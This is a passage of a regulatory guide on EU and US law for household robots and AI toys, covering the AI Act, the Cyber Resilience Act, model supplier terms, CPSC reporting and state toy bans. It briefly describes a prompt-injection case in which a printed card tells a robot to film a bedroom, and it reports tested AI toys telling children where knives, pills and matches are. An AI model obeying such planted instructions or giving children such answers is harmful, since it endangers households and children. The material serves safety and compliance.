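The rules on emotion recognition depend on where people use the robot. The Act bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical and safety uses. In the home, such a system is legal but high-risk under Annex III. If the home helper inferred its owner's mood from tone of voice, its maker would have the full AI Act duties from December 2027, even though the robot is machinery. Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, but Osborne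 Clarke expects it to be narrower than many providers think.

A business that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. A family using a robot privately has no such duty, so there may be no requirement to tell a babysitter that the robot is analyzing her mood. A small maker can avoid these issues by leaving out emotion recognition.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

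Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. The duty does not apply if it is obvious that the interaction is with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. One example is AI that only helps to operate a home appliance, so the floor cleaner should be exempt.

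The other three robots should disclose that they are AI. Visible motors make it more obvious that a robot is artificial, but a natural-sounding voice makes it less obvious. Makers cannot rely on the exception for obvious AI interactions if the likely users include children or other vulnerable people to whom the interaction is less obvious.

The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the manual, a tone or the word "assistant" is not enough. For a voice product, the European Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start. The talking toy could say, "I'm a computer inside a toy. I'm not a person." It should repeat this from time to time, because children may grow attached to it, and must answer truthfully if a child asks whether it is alive. Making the statement at the start of every conversation also informs visiting friends, whom the toy may not be able to recognise.

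In September 2026, the Commission proposed further rules in the KIDS Act, which would require providers of AI companions that children can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how a provider could test for a harm that may take a long time to appear. The proposal would affect the talking toy's design if the final definitions cover toys.

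### Marking generated content

Providers must also put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their AI generates, so software can detect where the content came from. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The talking toy's spoken answers are synthetic audio under the rule's wording. The Commission's guidelines exclude some content from the rule, so the maker should check them before redesigning the toy's speech.

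The easiest solution for a small company is to use a speech model that already adds an inaudible watermark, which the European Commission encourages model suppliers to provide. A provider that does not sign the voluntary code of practice on marking must show that its own method is equally adequate, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

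### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk AI, and notified bodies must accept it. Their quality management system can be proportionate to their size, and a firm with no partner or linked companies may simplify parts of it further. The amendment extended the simplified form and the proportionality rule to *small mid-caps*, companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees. It also relaxed the duty to train staff, so companies must support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a particular level.

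The limits on fines matter more to the home helper's maker. For most breaches of the AI Act, including failure to disclose that the robot is an AI, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, which is 54,000 euros for this company. Its maximum under the Cyber Resilience Act is 15 million euros. For practices the AI Act bans, the company's maximum is 7 percent of turnover, or 126,000 euros.

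The simplified paperwork will not automatically extend to machinery. The Commission must reflect the proportionality rule in its delegated acts, but it does not have to include the further simplification for independent small firms.

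## Building another company's AI model into the robot

The home helper's maker uses another company's AI model, so part of the robot's behaviour depends on a supplier that may not know the robot exists. EU law divides the duties between the two companies according to how the robot maker uses the model.

### Hosted, downloaded and fine-tuned models

With a *hosted* model like the home helper's, the integrator writes the standing instructions sent with each request, chooses what data to send and decides what the robot does with the reply. The supplier controls the rest, including when to shut the model down.

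The supplier of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The integrator downloads a copy and runs it on the robot or on rented servers. Nobody else can alter or retire that copy. However, the integrator has to deal with its faults alone, and a computer cheap enough for a 900-euro robot can run only a small model.

*Fine-tuning* means further training an existing model on new examples, such as thousands of household requests paired with the right instructions. An integrator can fine-tune a downloaded model itself or pay a supplier to fine-tune a hosted one, in which case the supplier usually keeps the weights. Fine-tuning can undo some of the supplier's safety work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even harmless training examples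 made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to answer dangerous requests.

### Models that output movements

The home helper's language model only picks a task, such as fetching the red cup, and ordinary software works out how to move the arm. A *vision-language-action model* does both jobs. It takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the movement itself. OpenVLA, an open-weight model that Kim and colleagues published in 2024, outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It repeats this with a new image about six times a second on a high-end desktop graphics card. An arm moving at 0.24 m/s, the highest speed calculated earlier for contact with a face, travels 4 cm between commands.

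When a model only chooses tasks, other software can compare each instruction with a list of permitted ones. A movement model outputs a stream of small displacements, which can't be checked this way. A safety controller can still cap the arm's speed, force and reach, but it can't detect that the arm is carrying hot tea towards a toddler at a permitted speed. A small maker using a movement model should therefore restrict what the robot may pick up and where it may work.

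### What the model supplier must tell the integrator

Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider of the model, and the robot maker is normally the provider of the AI system built around it. Article 53 sets duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Suppliers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

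According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the supplier must actively provide integrators with documentation covering:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the supplier's acceptable use policy
- its architecture, and the inputs and outputs it handles
- instructions and equipment needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it

A robot maker that doesn't get the model's documentation can complain to the European Commission's AI Office. Even complete documentation won't show how often the model gives a six-year-old dangerous advice, so the robot maker has to test that itself.

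Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose a *systemic risk*. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it bars commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require separate permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on this reading Llama is not exempt. An exempt supplier must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means needed to integrate it.

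Article 53 may not cover movement models, so their suppliers may owe the integrator no documentation under the Act. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that outputs only arm movements does not meet the second condition.

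A robot maker can also become the model's provider by accident. If a supplier clearly excludes use in the EU and an integrator sells a robot containing the model there, the European Commission (2025) considers the integrator to be the model's provider. This could easily happen to a company in Shenzhen that uses a Chinese hosted model whose terms limit it to mainland China. The company would then have to document the training of a model it did not train. Model providers can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the home helper's maker, the maximum would be 15 million euros, compared with 54,000 euros for most other breaches of the AI Act.

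### When fine-tuning makes the robot maker a model provider

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For large language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

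*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (the weights) and *D* is the number of *tokens*, or pieces of words, in the training data.

Suppose the home helper's maker downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that the supplier trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The maker fine-tunes the model on 20,000 example requests of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. That takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the threshold.

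If the maker can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model poses a systemic risk. By the Commission's method for estimating computation from hardware, an Nvidia A100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so it would need about seven years to reach the lower threshold.

The amount of computation is a rough guide to how much a model has changed. Training OpenVLA took 64 A100 chips 14 days, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by the same method. The language model it started from, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, a third of which is 2.8 × 10²². The OpenVLA training turned a text model into one that controls a robot arm, using less than half the computation that would indicate a new provider. The Commission could still find a significant change in capabilities,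 because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. Even then, the new provider would only have to document its modification and the data used for it.

When a robot maker fine-tunes a model through the supplier's service, it may be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would usually be the supplier. Either way, the robot maker remains responsible for the robot and the AI system inside it.

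### Article 25 and high-risk toys

Article 25 of the AI Act determines which company has the provider's duties for a high-risk system when several contributed to it. A company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A toy manufacturer is also the provider of any high-risk safety component sold in the toy under the manufacturer's name. If the talking toy's maker builds a general chatbot into the toy and the result is high-risk, it has the high-risk duties from 2 August 2028.

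The July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, specifies that the chatbot's developer must then give the toy maker enough technical documentation for the assessment, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have another reason to exclude high-risk uses, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if it is presented as broadly applicable without such an exclusion, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

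A separate paragraph requires suppliers of models and other parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The amended text exempts free open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. The publisher of an open-source model could therefore be exempt from Article 53's documentation duty and still need a written agreement with every maker of a high-risk toy that uses the model. That requirement seems hard to apply to a file that anyone can download. The licence might count as the agreement, but ordinary licences don't promise technical help.

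The home helper's maker can't rely on Article 25, because the robot's AI is not high-risk and the article no longer applies to machinery anyway. The maker needs a contract to get any help beyond what Article 53 provides for.

### The hosted model under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act treats some remote services as part of the product and calls them *remote data processing*. The definition, as quoted by cyberresilienceact.eu, covers only software designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. The home helper can't understand a request without its hosted model, so the classification depends on who developed the software. Manufacturers had long wanted to know how cloud services in general would be classified, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) called for an urgent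 answer.

In its March 2026 draft guidance, the European Commission limited "under the responsibility of the manufacturer" to software that a contractor builds solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications. Licensing a service that the supplier also sells to others does not qualify, even if the supplier adapts it slightly. According to SCHUTZWERK, the guidance adopted in July uses the same definition and treats a third party's generic storage service as a component. A hosted model that thousands of other customers use should therefore be a component too.

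| Arrangement | Is it part of the product? | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own server, which passes requests to the model | Yes, even on rented cloud machines | Meet all the security requirements |
| The supplier's hosted model | Probably not; treated like a component | Check the supplier and protect the robot against the model's failures |
| A hosted model fine-tuned through the supplier's service | Probably not, if it remains a licensed service | The same |
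| An open-weight model on servers the maker rents | Probably yes, because the maker sets up the software there | Meet all the requirements, and check the model as a bought-in part |
| An open-weight model on the robot | Yes | The same |

To check a component, the maker first works out what the robot needs from it, then looks for evidence in the supplier's documents and, where appropriate, runs its own tests. For a hosted model, the maker would check how the robot and the service identify each other, how long the supplier keeps the family's pictures, and how the supplier announces security problems.

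Some risks remain whatever the supplier does, such as *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text or speech from its surroundings as an instruction. The home helper could read a printed card with an instruction to film the bedroom, and no supplier can yet guarantee that its model will ignore it. The maker can require the owner to confirm in the app before the robot films or sends pictures to anyone. The draft guidance similarly expects the product itself to verify remote commands and to stay secure if a remote service fails.

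### When the supplier changes or retires the model

Hosted models rarely last as long as a robot. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced its retirement in April and switched it off in July. Preview versions are less stable than ordinary releases, but Anthropic, for example, promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If the home helper stays in use for eight years and each model lasts 18 months, the maker will have to replace the model five times.

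The laws use different tests to decide whether a new model makes the robot a new product:

| Law | When a change is substantial | Result for a new hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose | Usually not substantial, if the model handles the same requests and data |
| Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures | Not substantial for the home helper, if the separate controller still enforces the limits |
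| AI Act (high-risk systems only) | The original assessment did not plan for it, and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose | Quite possibly substantial for the talking toy; no effect on the home helper |

Replacing the model with one that can browse the web or remember earlier conversations could count as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, because both features give attackers new ways to influence the robot or obtain data.

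The robot maker will probably have to do the retesting. Under that Act, whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. Read literally, this could include a model supplier that changes its service without warning. But the supplier sells no robots and has no technical file for them, so an authority would probably turn to the company whose name is on the robot. According to Orrick, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unchanged. The maker must keep its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date even when the change is not substantial.

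If the maker can't replace a retired model, its robots may stop working. EU consumer sales law makes the seller liable for at least two years if a digital service that came with the product fails, so some buyers could claim a repair or their money back. Open-weight models avoid sudden retirement, but the maker may have to keep supporting old ones. It can stop fixing an old software version only if owners can move to the latest one at no extra cost, and SCHUTZWERK notes that new hardware counts as such a cost. If the next model needs a faster chip, the maker has to keep supporting the old one.

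### Preparing for a model change

Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the latest one. The home helper's maker should use a dated version and record which one each robot used and when. This prevents unannounced changes until the supplier retires that version.

Before each switch, the maker should run the same test requests on the old and new models. If 300 typical requests produce no dangerous instruction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At that rate, with 2,000 robots in use and 20 requests a day for each, there would be about 400 dangerous instructions a day.

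The limits on the robot have to work whatever the model outputs. The manufacturer can program the home helper to accept only instructions from a fixed list, such as "fetch", "put down" and "go to", and to refuse to handle objects on a second list that includes knives, medicines and hot drinks. If these checks fail, the separate safety controller still limits force and speed.

The robot also needs a way to work without the model. A small on-board speech recogniser could handle "stop", "come here" and "go to your charger", and the app could offer the same commands as buttons. The maker could keep a tested open-weight model ready as a replacement, though hosting it would add to the cost of every robot already sold.

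### What supplier contracts allow

A 15-person company normally accepts a large supplier's standard terms. Suppliers revise these terms often, and the examples here are from versions published up to late 2025.

The terms on children are a serious obstacle for the talking toy. Google bans use of the Gemini API in products aimed at under-18s or likely to be used by them. OpenAI's business terms prohibit customers from sending it the personal data of children under 13, and a six-year-old's recorded voice is personal data. Anthropic allows products for minors if the integrator adds safeguards such as age checks and content filters.

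Other clauses concern physical danger. Google's general API terms prohibit any use in which a failure of the service could lead to death or personal injury. The home helper's maker can argue that its safety controller prevents injury when the model fails. That argument would be much harder to make for a movement model that steers the small humanoid. OpenAI's usage policies bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions about product safety components without human review. Meta's policy for Llama bans using the model to operate "heavy machinery", a term that doesn't easily fit a 12 kg robot.

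Chinese makers have a more basic problem, because OpenAI and Google don't offer their model services in mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic also excluded companies more than half owned by firms based there, wherever those companies operate. The home helper's maker would probably choose a Chinese model, check that its terms allow use in the EU, and work out how to send pictures of European homes to the supplier in line with EU data protection law.

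The financial terms favour the supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic generally cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Google's general API terms use six months. If each of 2,000 home helpers uses 50 cents' worth of model use a month, the maker pays 12,000 euros a year, which is also the supplier's liability cap under the 12-month terms. Refunding those 2,000 robots would cost 1.8 million euros. Suppliers often promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims over the model's output, but not against injury claims. Llama's licence requires the integrator to indemnify Meta for claims arising from the integrator's use of the model. A cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, and liability law governs an injured person's rights against either company.

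### Tests of talking toys

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of AI toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. It bought four toys, but one could not hold an internet connection long enough for a proper test. Staff talked to the other three about dangerous objects, sex and other sensitive subjects, and examined the toys' privacy and parental controls. The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail. The toys' safeguards mostly held in short exchanges but weakened in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, which a maker would miss if it tested only single questions.

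OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for breaking its policies. FoloToy halted sales and announced a safety audit, but the bear was back on sale before the end of the month. The news site Futurism reported that buyers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models for it. OpenAI acted faster than a product safety authority normally could, but the bear's quick return suggests that OpenAI's checks on FoloToy were limited.

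In December PIRG reported that a talking rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo, advertised as using an OpenAI model, had also discussed sexual practices. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo. Toy makers can get access to a model through resellers, which makes a supplier's age rules harder to enforce. NBC News tested five toys that month, including one called Miiloo that explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife.

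Adults steered these conversations towards forbidden subjects, so the results show that such answers were possible but do not measure how often a child would hear them. In January 2026 the US non-profit Common Sense Media reported that 27 percent of responses from the toys it tested were inappropriate for children, but that figure also depends on the questions the testers chose.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched children under six play with Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to keep to the guidelines. A general safety rule had worked as designed but produced a bad answer for a small child, so a toy maker needs to test with children as well as with adults who try to provoke the toy.

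Some failures occur outside the AI model. In January 2026 WIRED reported that two security researchers had found about 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by the company Bondu on a web page open to anyone with a Google account. Bondu fixed the fault quickly. If parents needed the page to use one of the toy's functions, the Cyber Resilience Act would make Bondu responsible for securing the page, as with DJI's servers, whichever AI model the toy used.

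## Meeting consumer product rules in the United States

The toys that PIRG and NBC News tested were on sale in the United States, where no authority has to check a household robot before a shop sells it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals only with physical injury, and mainly after a hazard appears. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, increasingly, the states handle privacy, security and what a toy says to a child. Because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) no longer authorises new foreign-made mobile robots, we assume that the home helper obtained its authorisation earlier.

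### What the CPSC can and cannot do

The CPSC covers products that consumers use at home, at school or in recreation, including all four example robots. It can issue mandatory rules, ban products and press for recalls. Federal law requires it to rely on a voluntary industry standard when the standard would reduce the risk enough and companies are likely to follow it. The agency has issued no rule for household robots, so the UL 3300 standard remains optional. A small firm can use the CPSC's free online questionnaire, the *Regulatory Robot*, to find out which rules apply to its product.

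A voluntary standard can become almost compulsory after accidents. Between December 2015 and February 2016, the CPSC received reports of 52 hoverboard fires. It then warned makers and importers that boards not meeting a new UL standard could be seized or recalled. The agency could do the same with robots, but probably only after several had caught fire or hurt someone.

In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, the CPSC's acting chairman, Feldman (2026), told toy makers that the agency is "not a content regulator" and cannot act on emotional or psychological harm. It can act on physical harm only if the product's "physical characteristics or operation" directly cause it. Suppose a talking bear tells a child where the matches are and the child gets burned. On Feldman's reading, the match caused the injury, so the CPSC has no case against the bear. A lawyer could argue that talking is part of the bear's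 operation. The same problem arises if the home helper gives dangerous advice about cleaning products.

A later chairman could take a different view. In September, an appeals court upheld the president's dismissal of three commissioners, and a judge closed their case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). A new president could therefore quickly replace the agency's leadership and change its policy on AI.

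The CPSC has done little specific to AI. It held a hearing on connected products in 2018 but left privacy and data security off the agenda. In 2021 its staff proposed a way to screen products for AI that could contribute to a hazard, but no rule followed. Feldman said in February that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children.

Existing law covers software faults more easily. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature for silencing them with a wave of the hand could keep them from sounding. The company fixed connected alarms with an update that disabled the feature. If an attacker made the home helper's arm hit someone, that would also be a physical hazard within the CPSC's authority.

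### Rules for the home helper

No CPSC rule covers the home helper's main mechanical hazards, such as its moving arm, so its maker needs no laboratory test or certificate for them.

If the robot comes with a remote control that uses a coin cell, a rule under Reese's Law of 2022 applies. Opening the battery compartment must require a tool or two separate hand movements at the same time, and the importer must certify that the product complies. The rule does not apply to a remote that uses AAA batteries.

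The robot's lithium-ion battery is the greater fire hazard, but no mandatory federal safety standard covers it. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the CPSC's draft rule on lithium-ion batteries covers only micromobility products such as e-bikes. Transport law does require the battery type to pass tests for short circuits, heat and vibration before anyone ships the battery.

### Tests and certificates for the talking toy

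US law treats a product as a children's product if its maker designed or intended it primarily for children 12 or younger. A CPSC-accepted laboratory must test such a product, so the maker cannot rely on self-assessment, as it sometimes can in the EU.

The talking toy must meet ASTM F963, an industry toy standard that Congress made mandatory and the main one that applies here. It covers sharp points, sound levels, battery compartments and other physical hazards. Separate limits apply to lead and to phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic. None of the required tests covers what the toy says. The maker must put a permanent tracking label on the toy and test it again periodically, normally once a year, and after any material change. Very small producers can apply for relief from some of the outside testing.

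Batteries need particular care. CPSC's *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children's Toys* announced a recall of toys that violated the mandatory standard and exposed children to button cells. To get a refund, owners had to email a photograph of the toy in the rubbish.

The importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the rules the toy meets and the laboratory that tested it. Feldman said the CPSC is withdrawing its acceptance of Chinese laboratories that falsify reports, so a maker in Shenzhen should check the CPSC's list of accepted laboratories before paying for a test.

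### Electronic filing at import

Since 8 July 2026, importers have had to send the data in these certificates to the government electronically before the goods enter the country. According to the CPSC (2026), the change creates no new duty to test or certify and does not apply to goods made in the United States. Only goods that companies first bring into a foreign-trade zone, a secure area where they can store imports before clearing customs, have a later deadline, 8 January 2027. That date was unchanged as of 30 November, when Nordqvist (2026) described it in *US product safety e-filing rules reach foreign-trade zone shipments in January*.

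The filing duty covers only products that already need a certificate. The talking toy needs one, but the home helper needs one only if it has the coin-cell remote or another regulated part. Low-value parcels are not exempt, according to *Electronic Filing of Compliance Certificate Data Mandated* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

An importer can file the full certificate data with each shipment or enter it once in the CPSC's Product Registry and then send only reference numbers. Customs cannot process certificate data for international mail (Product Law Perspective, *New CPSC eFiling Requirement*, 2026), so the data for mailed toys must be in the registry before the parcels arrive. A toy maker that mails single orders from Shenzhen should therefore set up its registry entry before it starts taking orders.

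### Importers, distributors and Amazon

The Consumer Product Safety Act defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who imports a product. If a three-person company in Ohio imports the home helper, it has the same duties as the Shenzhen firm that makes it. The CPSC will probably turn to the Ohio company first, because an American court can enforce an order against it more easily.

Distributors and retailers must report hazards too. A *third-party logistics provider*, which only stores or transports goods it does not own, has no such duty. Amazon argued that it was a logistics provider when it stored and shipped other sellers' goods under its Fulfilled by Amazon programme. In July 2024 the CPSC decided that Amazon was a distributor of these goods and was responsible for recalling hazardous ones, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors.

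On 24 November 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's lawsuit challenging Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) orders that cover more than 400,000 products, the CPSC announced. Amazon can still appeal.

The Amazon ruling concerns goods that pass through the company's warehouses. If a manufacturer stores 500 home-helper robots there, Amazon now has good reason to ask for test reports before it accepts more. If the manufacturer only lists the robot on a marketplace and ships each one itself, the ruling gives the CPSC no clear basis for making the marketplace recall it.

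### The 24-hour report

A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC immediately when it has information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- The product breaks a safety standard or another rule that the CPSC enforces.
- It has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard.
- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A company that must report information to the CPSC "immediately" has 24 hours to do so, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance* (2026). The 24 hours start when the information reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand what it means. If the facts are unclear, CPSC rules allow the company to investigate, which should normally take no more than 10 working days. A company may report without admitting that its product is defective.

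The maximum penalty is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. Each robot can count as a separate violation, so 143 unreported robots could reach the cap. Congress requires the CPSC to adjust these amounts every five years, and new amounts are due to apply to violations from 1 January 2027. The treadmill seller Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed in August to pay close to the maximum for late reporting of a fall hazard, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). The CPSC must consider a company's size, so a 15-person firm would probably pay far less.

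### A timeline for two injuries

Suppose the Ohio company has sold 500 home helpers, and the arm injures two people in March 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | An owner writes that the arm hit her cheek and left a bruise. The company asks for the robot's logs and starts investigating. |
| Monday 8 March | A second owner reports a cut that needed stitches, which CPSC rules count as a serious injury. If the cause is unclear, the company has until Monday 22 March to investigate. |
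| Friday 12 March, 15:00 | Engineers find that one batch of safety controllers left the factory with the arm's speed limit switched off. The company now has reportable information, so it cannot use the remaining investigation days. |
| Monday 15 March, 15:00 | The report is due, because CPSC deadlines do not run at weekends. The company also stops selling the robot. |
| Monday 12 April | This is the last day to start a recall under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, which allows 20 working days from the report. In return, CPSC staff make no preliminary finding that the robot is defective. |

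The recall remedy could be an update that restores the speed limit, as in the Nest case, but the company would also have to reach owners whose robots are offline.

The first complaint may well go to the maker's support desk in Shenzhen, so the importer's contract should require the maker to forward injury reports the same day. Each company must report to the CPSC unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information. A company that leaves complaints unread can still be penalized, because the penalty rules also cover what a reasonable person in its position would have known.

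### The FTC, privacy and security

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If the home helper's sales page promised that pictures never leave the house, but the robot sent them to a hosted model, the claim would be deceptive. Poor security can also count as unfair. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting staff watch customers' private videos and failing to stop hackers from taking over cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but its orders often require the company to run a security programme for 20 years.

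No federal law sets a minimum support period for connected products. FTC staff looked at the web pages of 184 smart products in 2024 and found that 89 percent did not state how long the maker would supply updates.

The rules for children's data are stricter. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. A company does not need consent for a voice recording that it uses only to answer the child's request, deletes at once and shares with no one else. The talking toy sends speech to another firm's model, so its maker should plan to get consent. Amendments that companies have had to follow since April 2026 also require a written security programme and limits on how long data is kept. The parent must consent separately before the model supplier can train on the recordings.

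Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, but they can be hard to collect from a small foreign firm. In 2025 the FTC accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys, of letting a third party in China collect children's locations through its app without consent. The settlement set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay.

The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for connected consumer devices that the FCC created in 2024, has had little effect. No product carried the mark when UL Solutions, the lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025, after the FCC had begun to investigate the company's ties to China. Equipment that the FCC considers a national security risk and has placed on its Covered List cannot carry the mark.

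Since 2020, state laws in California and Oregon have required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, it must have a unique password or make the owner set a new one before first use. The home helper already does this to meet the EU's radio rules.

State privacy laws are harder to follow. There are about 20 of them, according to the Mondaq article, but many apply only to companies above a certain size. California's main privacy law generally covers companies with more than about $25 million in revenue or with data on at least 100,000 people or households, and the home helper's maker is far below both. Illinois's biometric privacy law has no such threshold. It requires a company to get written consent before scanning someone's face, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per person. If the home helper recognised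 faces without consent in 100 Illinois homes with three people each, the residents' claims could total between $300,000 and $1.5 million, and visitors could sue as well.

### State laws on talking toys

California and New York have both decided to ban toys like the talking toy for several years. Neither ban is in force yet.

| State | Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243: disclosure and safety duties for companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
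| California | SB 867: ban on toys that include a companion chatbot | Signed 10 September; starts 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule; ends 1 January 2031 |
| New York | Five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots | Signed 24 November; starts 22 February 2027 |
| Maryland | Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Not law |

California's ban defines a toy as a product for play by children under 16, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). A *companion chatbot* gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The talking toy fits that description. A maker could argue that the description excludes a toy with no memory of earlier conversations, but a child may still treat that toy as a friend. The ban covers making and selling toys with companion chatbots, so families may keep the ones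 they own. People who sue can seek damages, a court order and legal fees, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867* (2026).

New York's ban applies to stuffed animals, dolls and robots that hold conversations with children over the internet. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). In either state, advertising the home helper as a playmate could bring it under the ban.

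Maryland's bill would have allowed AI toys but required safety assessments before sale and limits on data use, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026). A review panel in the attorney general's office would have audited makers. The legislature's record shows no action after a committee hearing in March.

Paediatricians and consumer groups backed California's ban. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected that the ban applies regardless of the safeguards a maker builds in, which removes the incentive to build them. The Toy Association, the industry's trade body, also opposes moratoriums and prefers further study, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Reason's objection is serious because the ban treats careful and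 careless makers alike. However, PIRG found that safeguards weakened during long conversations, and there is no accepted test a careful maker could use to show that its toy is different. Maryland's approach would have needed such a test from the first day.

Makers might also argue that federal toy law overrides the state bans. Feldman's speech makes that argument harder, because the CPSC denies having authority over the harm the states are trying to prevent.

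### Whether existing law is enough

Feldman argues that the CPSC has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over physical hazards in products with AI. The duty to report a defect is the same whether the cause is a loose screw or a bad update, and industry standards can change faster than regulations. The hoverboard and Nest cases support this view because in both, the law covered a new kind of product without a new rule.

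A litigator writing on Mondaq argues that there is no coherent framework for home humanoids and that lawmakers wrote the existing rules with Roombas and robot arms in mind. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees a gap in federal rules on psychological harm, which the states are filling unevenly.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Feldman is discussing injuries and the critics mostly privacy and conversation. Feldman is largely right about the CPSC's powers over injuries, but those powers depend on someone noticing the harm. A company breaks no federal safety rule by selling the home helper without a risk assessment, and its first legal duty may arise when it learns that the arm has hurt someone. By then a small importer may have sold its last robot and closed, leaving nobody to file the report or pay for the recall.

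## The US bar on new foreign-made mobile robots

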